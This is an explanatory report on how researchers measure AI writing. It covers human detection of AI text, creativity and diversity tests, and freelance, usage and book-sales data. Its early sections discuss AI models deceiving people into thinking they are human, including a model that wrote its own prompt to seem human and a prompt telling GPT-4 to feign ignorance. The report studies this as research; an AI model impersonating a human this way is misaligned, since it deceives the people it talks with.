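A score of 50% shows that these interrogators couldn't detect a difference, but one may still exist. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguished an undetected difference from no difference, using written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people saw pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and were asked to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's. The researchers measured participants' sensitivity to the difference on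 a scale where 0 means guessing.

| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy of a simple statistical classifier | 98% | 93% |

The classifier could still identify nearly all of GPT-5's answers using only a dozen features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. People did much worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4, although most of the evidence was still in the text. GPT-5 used that evidence well as a judge, with a sensitivity of about 2. So human and AI text converged less than the fall in human detection suggests. Much of that convergence was in length, because GPT-4's answers were conspicuously longer than people's and GPT-5's were much less so.

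### Finnish, group chats and speech

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish with GPT-5.2 and no time limit (*Cultural Competence in Context*). They expected the model to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 too uncertain to count.

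Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model passed. But the experiment had so few games that interrogators who could spot the machine two-thirds of the time might easily have produced the same result. It also had no weak chatbot like ELIZA to test whether these interrogators could catch a poor imitator. The most interesting feature of the experiment is that GPT-5.2 wrote its own prompt after reading the human players' instructions. Models with the basic prompt had mostly failed in the American student group. If a larger study confirmed the Finnish result, it would suggest that newer models can work out for themselves how to seem human.

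The interrogators also explained their choice after every exchange, 178 times in all. When they judged by the language, they were wrong far more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Segersven and Henttonen give the example of an interrogator who cited a missing comma and a word like "gonna." The interrogators did somewhat better when they looked for memories, feelings and tastes.

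People are better at detecting AI when the format provides clues. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and several AIs in a group chat, and human judges were right 72% of the time. The AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, whereas the Finnish software had prompted GPT-5.2 to match the length of the human answer. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, human judges were correct about 73% of the time. One line of instructions can set the length of an AI's messages, so a drop in detection in group chats could come from a very small change.

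### Articles and stories

AI should be harder to detect in prose than in conversation, because readers can't question the author. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested people who only read transcripts of Turing tests. They judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people. But an article gives readers several hundred words to examine, whereas messages in the three-party games were limited to 300 characters.

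*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether readers could tell AI writing from human writing, using 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers saw the articles in random order, in batches of 60, and labeled each one as human or AI.

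Four readers who never used language models, or never used them for writing, correctly identified 57% of the AI articles in the first batch but also mislabeled more than half of the human ones as AI, so they did little better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Readers who believe they can always spot AI prose may be similarly overconfident, because in ordinary life nobody tells them which texts they missed.

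Another five readers, who regularly used language models for writing or editing, correctly identified 93% of the AI articles in that batch and mislabeled only 3% of the human ones as AI. Their majority vote was right on 299 of all 300 articles. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which answers were wrong. The group is small, and four of the readers were recruited because they resembled the fifth, who had scored almost perfectly. Still, all four then did well on articles they had never seen, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

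The AI articles came from the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. In one batch, the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased, and in another they told o1-pro to write more like a human. The readers' majority vote was correct for every article in both batches. In the Turing tests, by contrast, a persona was enough to fool most interrogators. The longer texts and the readers' experience probably each explain part of the difference. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others in the 2026 Turing tests, but Jones and Bergen asked about chatbot use in general, not about daily work reading and correcting a model's prose.

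There is a similar divide between readers of fiction. When Ismayilzada and colleagues asked judges which five-sentence stories came from a machine, the two experts were much more reliable than the lay readers. Experts in *Art or Artifice?* also attributed most of the GPT stories to AI. The GPT stories date from 2023, and the five-sentence ones came from models available by early 2025, so neither study shows whether experts could still recognize AI fiction from late 2026.

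### Judges who learn

The frequent users' strong results suggest that people can learn to detect AI. In the 2023 Turing test, interrogators became more accurate as they played more games, though better players may also have been more likely to keep playing. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not GPT-4's.

The cues people learn for spotting AI text are partly specific to a model. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses. This expert caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-written. Another expert caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but then only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the o1-pro articles written to seem more human. Like the interrogators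 in Finland, this expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

A detection rate depends on how familiar the judges are with a model as well as on how the model writes. Readers in 2026 might recognize a GPT-4o article more easily than readers of the same article did in 2024. A new model may be harder to detect for its first few months, until people learn its habits. If researchers tested each model only when it came out, the detection rate could hold steady for years even as models got much better at imitating people, because readers would also have gotten much better at recognizing AI writing.

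Showing the same readers old and new texts on the same day would avoid some of this. If they caught 95% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of a 2026 model's, their general skill couldn't explain the gap. The gap could still come from their greater familiarity with GPT-4o, so researchers would also need to let them read plenty of the new model's prose beforehand.

### Detectable and still preferred

A reader can tell AI text from human text by a single dependable difference, even one that gives her no reason to prefer either. Suppose a model's condolence letters never contain a spelling mistake, while half of the letters people write contain at least one. She could use the mistakes to identify many of the human letters, but nobody would want to receive a letter because of them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, typing errors were among the features that best identified the human answers.

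Health professionals mostly preferred ChatGPT's replies to medical questions on Reddit, although the length of those replies would have made them easy to identify. Knowing the source can change readers' opinions, as the author labels did in the empathy study, so readers may like a text less once they recognize it as AI-written. That change would come from their view of AI and would occur even if the writing were excellent.

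A text can also pass as human without being very good. The most successful prompt of 2023 instructed GPT-4 to be bad at mathematics, to know little and never to use a full sentence where a word or two would do. An adviser who behaved this way would be useless. In the later three-party games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time and made small talk in 61% of games. Ignorance of something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a more knowledgeable model has to leave more of its knowledge out of its answers to pass such a test.

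Some of the signs that give AI prose away are also real faults. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study often pointed to formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and a lack of originality. They also pointed to overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial," and to the models' tendency to write "notes" or "explains" instead of "says." Removing the empty endings would improve a model's writing, but switching to "says" would make it harder to detect without making it much better to read.

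Researchers may therefore learn more about progress from the reasons readers give than from the detection rate. They could ask readers to mark whatever gave each article away and say whether it made the article worse. If readers caught 95% of articles in both 2024 and 2026, but their reasons changed from stale ideas to harmless punctuation habits, the prose would have improved without becoming harder to detect.

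## Divergent-thinking tests and measures of novelty and diversity

A lack of originality was one of the faults that helped experienced readers recognize AI articles. Psychologists have tests of originality that measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in response to an open question. These tests don't require judging finished prose, and a language model can take them in the same form as a person.

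### Uses for a brick and ten unrelated words

The Alternate Uses Task asks for unusual uses of a common object. Suppose someone answers "brick" with "build a wall," "build a barbecue," "hold down papers" and "grind it into red pigment and paint a mural." Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, describe four ways to score such a list:

- *Fluency* is the number of uses, here four.
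- *Flexibility* is the number of categories they fall into, here three, because two of the uses are construction.
- *Originality* is how rare each use is among everyone's answers. Many people think of a wall and few think of pigment.
- *Elaboration* is the amount of detail, and the pigment answer has the most.

Fluency, the number of answers given, means little for a model because it can list four uses or four hundred on request. Fluency also affects originality scores, because people who give more answers tend to score higher on originality.

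The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. The participant names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears in a huge collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. For two embeddings u and v,

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

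cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words, times 100.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let "cat" be (4, 3), "dog" (3, 4) and "liberty" (4, −3), so that each has length 5. The similarity of "cat" and "dog" is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. The distance is 0.72 between "cat" and "liberty" and 1 between "dog" and "liberty." The three distances average 0.59, which gives a score of 59.

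The original version scores only the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, according to Silicon Canals. Some later studies score all ten words, or 45 pairs.

### Models against people

Early results favored AI models. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, gave both of these tests and a third to GPT-4 and 151 people. GPT-4's answers were more original and elaborate, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of answers.

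People did better in larger studies. In a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Dawei Wang and colleagues compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses on the Divergent Association Task. People scored slightly higher on average, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). The difference must be small, because *Beating the Bot* (HKU Bulletin, 2026) reports both averages as about 79.

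The spread of scores differed much more, with people ranging from about 35 to 95 and models from about 70 to 85. Some of this difference comes from comparing thousands of individuals with a few models that each answered many times. One person who took the test a thousand times would probably have a narrow range too. The models' narrow range still matters, because millions of people get their ideas from the same few models.

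*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a sample of 100,000 people. Several leading models beat the average person, but the top half of people had a higher average than any model. If scores follow a bell curve, that average lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still fall short of it. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, it averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of people.

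Divergent-thinking tests show little progress between model generations. GPT-4-turbo scored lower than GPT-4, and later versions didn't consistently improve. Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in early 2025 and found no gain over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the Alternate Uses Task, every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers.

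Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4. They collected 700 lists from each of 35 models and found that larger models scored higher, but with shrinking gains. The curve they fitted is

score = constant + 11.37x − 2.87x²

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size, apparently in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On that reading the curve peaks at about 96 billion parameters and is 3 points lower at one trillion. The decline may not be real, since a curve of this form has to turn somewhere and the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are outside estimates. But the study gives no sign that larger models will keep getting better at the task.

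### What the scores predict

In people, these tests are only a modest guide to creative work, so a flat score is not especially worrying. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. It therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in those measures (0.27 squared).

The tests may predict even less for a model, because it may have read the tests, articles about them and sample answers, as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn for the Alternate Uses Task. A person who had memorized ten unrelated words would score high whether or not she was imaginative. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have relied on a single memorized list, because raising its temperature made its lists more varied and raised its scores. The models also followed the instructions, since they all scored higher when asked for unrelated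 words than when asked for any ten words.

Checking whether models that do well on these tests also write well would give more direct evidence. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by giving the same models eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and coding. It combines 17 automatic measures into scores from 0 to 1. Of the measures judged by a language model, it includes only those on which human annotators agreed moderately well with one another and the model's judgments were similar to theirs. Five of the 14 story tests from *Art or Artifice?* met both criteria.

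The averages below come from their results for each model.

| Domain | Ten smaller open models | Seven large models |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent thinking | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Creative writing | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics and coding | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The large models have a much bigger lead in writing and reasoning than in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues suggest that developers train for the first two and neglect the third.

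Across all 17 models, the divergent-thinking and writing scores have a correlation of about 0.68. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the two groups of models. Among the ten smaller models alone, it is only about 0.14. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the pattern suggests that a divergent-thinking test can distinguish a strong model from a weak one without showing which of two similar models writes better stories.

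The combined scores rose with release date, unlike the results of Haase and colleagues. Several measures reward answers that differ from existing texts or known solutions, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that newer models have an advantage because they have had more chance to see these in training. That advantage may explain some of the rise. None of the 17 models was released in 2026, so the results can't show whether the rise continued.

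### Original answers and varied answers

Hou and colleagues distinguish novelty from diversity, which creativity scores can conflate. *Novelty* is how far one output departs from the usual, while *diversity* is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. If a model answered every request for a lighthouse story with the same startling plot, its stories would have high novelty and no diversity. If it instead gave each person a different plot familiar from old films, its stories would be diverse but not novel.

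Researchers measure novelty against different reference points. A coding test may compare a solution with known human solutions, while a story test may measure how abruptly the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. In *CreativityPrism*, models' scores on two such measures had a correlation of −0.25. It would therefore be hard to say that models had become more novel without specifying the reference point.

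The Divergent Association Task measures the diversity of words within one list but does not measure repetition between lists. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's. The most common word in people's lists was "car," at 1.4%. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 words at random from people's answers and 1,000 from the models'. The sample from people contained 577 different words, and the sample from the models contained 181.

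The two qualities can also move in opposite directions. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some writers received story ideas from an AI and others worked alone. According to Patel and colleagues, the stories written with AI ideas were judged more creative and better written, but they were also more alike. The suggestions helped each writer but resembled one another, so a magazine editor who receives a hundred of these stories may not be better off, even though someone who reads only one is.

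Most ways of measuring progress in writing would detect an improvement in quality but miss a loss of variety. An arena voter compares two stories and can't see whether the winning model gives other users much the same plot. Expert panels and LLM judges also usually assess only one or two stories at a time, so ratings could rise for years while models' stories became more alike.

### Repetition within and between models

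Jiang and colleagues measured how repetitive models' answers to open-ended requests are. They had each of 25 models answer 100 queries from their Infinity-Chat collection, 50 times per query. They embedded whole answers and calculated the cosine similarity between them. For 79% of model-query pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. In one case, two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

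Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline the similarity between answers to different queries, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this baseline is far too low, since any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They instead measured the similarity between answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief." These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that at least 61% of all pairs of answers to the same query exceeded 0.8. So some repetition remains under the stricter comparison, but much of the original contrast came from the choice of baseline.

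The models' metaphors for time were also very repetitive, but not in the way the first paper described. Jiang and colleagues reported two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original team's responses, it found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

People might also give similar answers, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline. According to Neuroscience News, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same standard creativity tests to people and to a broad range of models. The models' answers were more alike than the people's, and this tendency appeared across the Gemini, GPT and Llama families. Nobody has yet shown how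 large the difference is for ordinary requests.

Newer models seem to repeat themselves about as much as older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including several from 2025 and 2026. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, which is close to the earlier result, although the models and prompts were different.

### Three years of answers

Patel and colleagues measured the trend directly, with 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 by 12 providers. Each model answered ten Alternate Uses prompts and the 100 Infinity-Chat queries once. The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped in order into nine periods of three release months. Within each period, they compared only models from different providers, averaging the cosine distance between two models' answers over all the prompts. They then fitted a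 straight line to these distances across the nine periods.

| Prompts | Distance in the earliest period | Distance in the latest period | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Infinity-Chat queries | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

A provider with many models could dominate such a comparison. To prevent this, the researchers randomly picked one model per provider in each period and refitted the line, repeating the process 1,000 times. Every line sloped downward for both sets of prompts, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. It could still depend on the ten objects, the embedding model or the earliest periods, which contain few models and have the most influence on the slope.

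Patel and colleagues conclude that models are "becoming less creative" at open-ended tasks, but they didn't measure the originality or quality of any answer, so their data don't support this. Two models' answers can grow more alike because both models have stopped making mistakes. If a weak model from 2023 misunderstood the task and a stronger one didn't, their answers would be very different, and they would become more similar as the weaker model improved. Answers can also converge on ideas that are individually rare.

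Length could also produce much of the measured decline on the Alternate Uses Task. The researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text and didn't control for its length. Suppose that the embedding of a list is roughly the average of the embeddings of its uses, and that any two uses have similarity s. For two lists of n uses drawn at random from the same pool,

distance between lists ≈ (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s + n × s)

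With s = 0.2, lists of four uses would be 0.50 apart and lists of six would be 0.40 apart, because the peculiarities of individual uses average out in a longer list. A move from four uses to six could therefore reproduce the whole decline, even if the models drew on the same range of ideas. The study can't rule this out, though the calculation doesn't show that it happened. Shared formatting, such as a bold label before each use, could have a similar effect.

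Having only one answer per prompt from each model also makes the distances between models hard to interpret, because they depend partly on how much each model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If every model had become more consistent, the distances would shrink even if the models' typical answers had stayed just as different. With 50 answers from each model, the researchers could have compared the distance between answers from different models with the distance between answers from the same model.

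The Infinity-Chat decline is harder to attribute to a single quirk of the task, because the queries are varied. But it is small, about 0.013 over the full period, or 4% of the starting distance, and is most visible since 2025. It might not appear with a different embedding model. The study is fair evidence that models' lists of alternate uses have become more similar, and weaker evidence that their answers to ordinary requests have.

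A follow-up study could settle much of this by asking every model for exactly ten uses, embedding each use separately and collecting many answers per model. People should also mark which uses express the same idea, since embedding distance is only a proxy for that, and rate the uses for originality and usefulness.

### Restoring diversity

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a given topic. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to think of what most models would write and then do something else. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% of the responses that the labeling model could classify to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the share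 of responses that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers also didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

*A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, the preprint of Wang and colleagues' study, reports that models scored lower on the Divergent Association Task when given a similar instruction, to answer as a genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie. It also reports that repeated instructions to be more creative led models to invent fake answers. A persona may therefore make a model's answers more varied across many attempts without making any single list more diverse.

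Developers can also change how a model picks each word. Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling, which considers fewer words when the model is more confident. It reduced the most extreme repetition but left most answers very similar to one another. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about such methods in general, because the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity.

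Jiang and colleagues argue that training should preserve diversity by default, so that users don't have to ask for it, but they didn't test a training method. Low diversity may come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and others, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs less diverse than fine-tuning on examples alone. A developer could reward a model both for good answers and for answers that differ from its others. The balance would be hard to set, because nonsense is also diverse, and a reward model that can't reliably distinguish good stories from bad ones could easily reward strangeness instead of quality.

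## Freelance demand, usage and readership as evidence of quality

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. If clients stop hiring copywriters, or readers buy machine-written novels, those choices may be evidence of quality even though nobody has rated a text. Choices can also show whether anyone wants the writing, which creativity tests and diversity measures don't. The people choosing have more at stake than arena voters, because they spend their own money or have to live with the result.

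Suppose a shop owner needs a product page translated. She thinks a freelancer's translation would be worth $60 to her and a chatbot's would be worth $35. The freelancer charges $40, and the chatbot is free. She would come out $20 ahead with the freelancer and $35 ahead with the chatbot, so she uses the chatbot, although she knows its translation is worse. If next year's model produces a translation worth $50 to her, she will make the same choice, and the improvement won't show up in market data.

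Better output therefore affects demand only when it changes a buyer's decision, which also depends on other things. The buyer has to notice that the output is better, which is hard if she can't read the target language. She also weighs price, speed and convenience. She may object to AI writing on principle or worry that her customers will, and disclosure rules affect whether they find out. Researchers see her choice only if she makes it on a platform they have data from.

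### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Demand on freelance platforms responds to AI faster than ordinary employment does. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that employment contracts are rigid and that an employee's job bundles many tasks, such as answering email and attending meetings. A client on a freelance platform buys one task at a time and can choose not to post another.

Two studies used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The method compares the change in an exposed group, such as writers, with the change over the same months in a group that AI affects less. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens between them is the effect of the release.

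Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, applied the method to Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT lost both work and earnings. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts instead. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work, within eight months of the release according to the journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*

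The 21% fall is relative to manual-intensive posts, so the actual number of writing and coding posts may have fallen by less. If manual-intensive posts grew by 10% while writing and coding posts fell by 13%, the relative fall would still be 21% (0.87 ÷ 1.10 = 0.79). The figure also combines writing with coding, so it can't show whether clients replaced writers sooner than programmers. Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall for image work after image-generating tools appeared, and illustrations don't have verifiable answers either. Clients seem willing to give AI such work when they can judge the result themselves.

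These falls in freelance demand are poor evidence that ChatGPT wrote well. It launched with GPT-3.5, and the experts in *Art or Artifice?* rated that model's short stories very poorly. A client who needs 80 words about a garden hose only needs a model that writes adequate copy at a much lower price than a freelancer, even if it can't end a story well.

For freelance demand to measure progress, it would have to fall further as better models arrived. Both studies measure what happened when generative AI became available, so they don't show how much GPT-4 or its successors added. Extending the series to 2026 wouldn't settle this, because clients adopt new tools gradually. Job posts could keep falling for years while more clients learned to use a model no better than the one from 2022. Posts could also level off while models improved, if the easy jobs had already gone and the remaining clients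 wanted interviews, legal responsibility or a particular author's name.

Researchers could test whether demand for freelance writing fell because more clients adopted AI or because the models improved by sorting jobs by difficulty, using posts from before ChatGPT. If demand for product descriptions fell in 2023 and demand for ghostwritten speeches began to fall only after a later model came out, adoption alone would be an unlikely explanation, since clients for both kinds of work had access to the same tools.

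Stephany (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*. He argues that freelancers with commodified skills are struggling, while those who offer complex expertise adapt by using AI themselves. That fits the idea that models can replace routine writing but not the most demanding kind. To measure progress, one would also need to know whether the range of writing that models can replace had changed.

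Hui and colleagues found no evidence that a strong record of past performance and employment reduced freelancers' losses, and some evidence that top freelancers suffered more. This can be consistent with Stephany's account, because a translator with perfect reviews may still work mostly on standard contracts. Top freelancers may also charge more, so clients would save more by replacing them. The result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could match the best writers, because it covers a range of exposed occupations and a highly rated Upwork freelancer isn't necessarily comparable to an established novelist.

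### What people ask ChatGPT to do

Chatbot usage records cover many more people than records from a freelance platform. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studies the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Software sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and writing was the main use at work.

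Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in roughly the year to mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If people use a tool more for what it does well, the drop might mean that ChatGPT had become worse at writing, or at least that its other abilities had improved faster.

But total use was growing so fast that people sent far more writing requests than before. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that work and non-work messages were about equal in June 2024, and that by July 2025 work messages had more than tripled and non-work messages had increased about eightfold. Total messages therefore grew by a factor of about

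0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5

and writing messages by about

5.5 × 24% ÷ 36% ≈ 3.7

The rise in personal use also lowered writing's share of ChatGPT messages, because writing is less common in personal messages than in work messages. In mid-2025, writing made up about 40% of work messages. Work accounted for 27% of all messages and writing for 24%, so writing must have made up about 18% of personal messages. At those same rates, an even split between work and personal use would have put writing's overall share at 29%. The shift toward personal use could therefore explain about 5 of the 12 percentage points that writing lost.

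Better writing from a model can reduce the number of messages users send. A user who needed four attempts to get a usable cover letter in 2024 might need only one from a later model. She would send three fewer requests, even though she was happier with the result. Other users may have moved their writing to company accounts, which these figures exclude.

UNU reports that two-thirds of writing requests involve changing text that the user supplies. In *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, 10.6% of all conversations are requests for edits or criticism, 8% for personal writing or communication, 4.5% for translation and only 1.4% for fiction. Fiction is thus about 6% of the writing category, so a large improvement or decline in the quality of stories would barely affect total writing use.

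Editing tests a writer less than drafting does, because the user has already decided what to say and can compare the new version with what she meant. If models were becoming better writers, people might ask them for whole drafts more often and supply less text of their own. That trend would be more informative than writing's share of usage, although people could also delegate more because they cared less about the result.

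OpenAI has kept publishing usage data. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messaging on consumer accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. This presumably means its share of messages, because Chatterji and colleagues found that the number of work messages was growing. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses. Requests involving images and other media had risen to 7.8% of messages since a new image generator was released in April. Because shares add up to 100%, a better image generator can lower writing's share even if the model's prose stays the same. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex.

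Following the same users over time avoids some of these problems, because newcomers with different interests can't change the mix of users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says that people who joined at the same time become more active as the months pass, and attributes this to better models and to users discovering new uses. Discovering new uses can increase activity without any improvement in quality. A man who first used ChatGPT for emails and now also uses it for recipes sends more messages, but his emails may be no better than before.

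Practical guidance, which includes everyday advice, makes up about 29% of messages. People clearly find it worthwhile to ask, but this may be partly because a chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing and doesn't get impatient. Users may also keep asking even when the advice is bad if they have trouble recognizing bad advice, as participants in the Oxford health trial did.

### Do readers choose AI books?

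Amazon's Kindle store allows a closer comparison, because books by people and books containing AI text compete for the same readers. Most buyers can't tell which is which. Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated content, though not about AI assistance, and Amazon doesn't tell customers. Sales are therefore close to a blind test, except that buyers also see the cover, the price and the author's name.

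*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses the store to study how AI books compare with human ones and whether the gap is closing. New titles rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram Labs' AI detector and counted any book that wasn't entirely human-written as an AI book. More than half of the books released in 2025 met that definition.

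The researchers had no sales figures for the books they studied, so they measured quality by the number of customer ratings each book received, whether good or bad. Among earlier Kindle books with known sales, the correlation between the logarithms of sales and number of ratings was nearly 0.4 after a month and 0.6 after about seven months. Older books have had more time to collect ratings, so the researchers projected every book's count to six years after release.

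AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human books in the same category and month. The ratings they did get were about 0.2 stars lower, and their sales ranks were worse. The 61% comes from a regression on the logarithm of ratings, in which AI books had a coefficient of −0.945:

shortfall = 1 − e^(−0.945) ≈ 61%

Reimers and Waldfogel could also compare books by the same author in a smaller set of 9,120 books from eight subcategories, including fantasy, world history and US travel. The table converts their coefficients into percentages in the same way.

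| Shortfall in ratings for AI books | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all human books | 89% | 84% | 78% |
| Compared with the same author's human books | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| Same comparison, for an author's first AI book | 35% | 31% | 33% |

In the top row, an average AI book from 2023 got about 11% as many ratings as a human one, and an AI book from 2025 got about 22%. The gap narrowed because AI books got more ratings, while human books got about as many as before.

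Much of that improvement came from a change in who was using AI. Inexperienced authors and those whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to adopt it, and better authors joined them later. In comparisons between books by the same author, the shortfall shrank only from 35% to 29%. That change is far smaller than the uncertainty, since the 2023 figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 55%.

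Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing within authors to better technology, because an author's experience with AI didn't have a significant effect. This is hard to accept given the bottom row, where the shortfall, after they allowed for experience, went from 35% to 33% and was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2024. The data are consistent with models having improved a good deal or not at all.

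Even a comparison within one author's work can mislead. An author may write the book she cares about without AI and use AI for one she wants to finish in a weekend, so the AI book would do worse whatever the model's ability. The six-year projection could also create some of the apparent progress, because it applies the same growth curve to all books of a given age. If readers lose interest in AI books sooner than in human ones, the ratings of a 2023 book would already reflect that, but those of a book released in late 2025 would not. The newer book would look better only because readers had had less time to lose interest in it.

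A skilled author might rework AI text until the detector classified it as human, and any success the book had would then count toward the results for human-written books. AI could therefore contribute to many good books without improving the average for books classified as AI.

### Novels, daily sales and scale

Travel guides and self-help books were among the fastest-growing categories on Kindle, so the overall results aren't mainly about fiction. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 mostly self-published genre novels that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They had daily sales figures from a major publisher and ran the full text of each book through Pangram's detector. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20.0% of titles but earned 11.3% of revenue in the period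 around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and earned 72.5%. Relative revenue per title was therefore

(11.3 ÷ 20.0) ÷ (72.5 ÷ 62.9) ≈ 0.49

so a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as a book with none.

The AI books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't show that the books got better, because their share of new releases rose too, and an author who publishes ten times as many equally mediocre books will sell more copies in total. One romance author reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. Measuring improvement would require comparing revenue per title across release years.

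That gap narrowed, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, because books without AI text came to earn less. They think the market was getting crowded, since the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold. If so, AI books could catch up with human ones commercially without being any better written. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that AI books lag behind human ones and that the gap is shrinking, but in their data human books held steady. They counted ratings rather than revenue and included every category.

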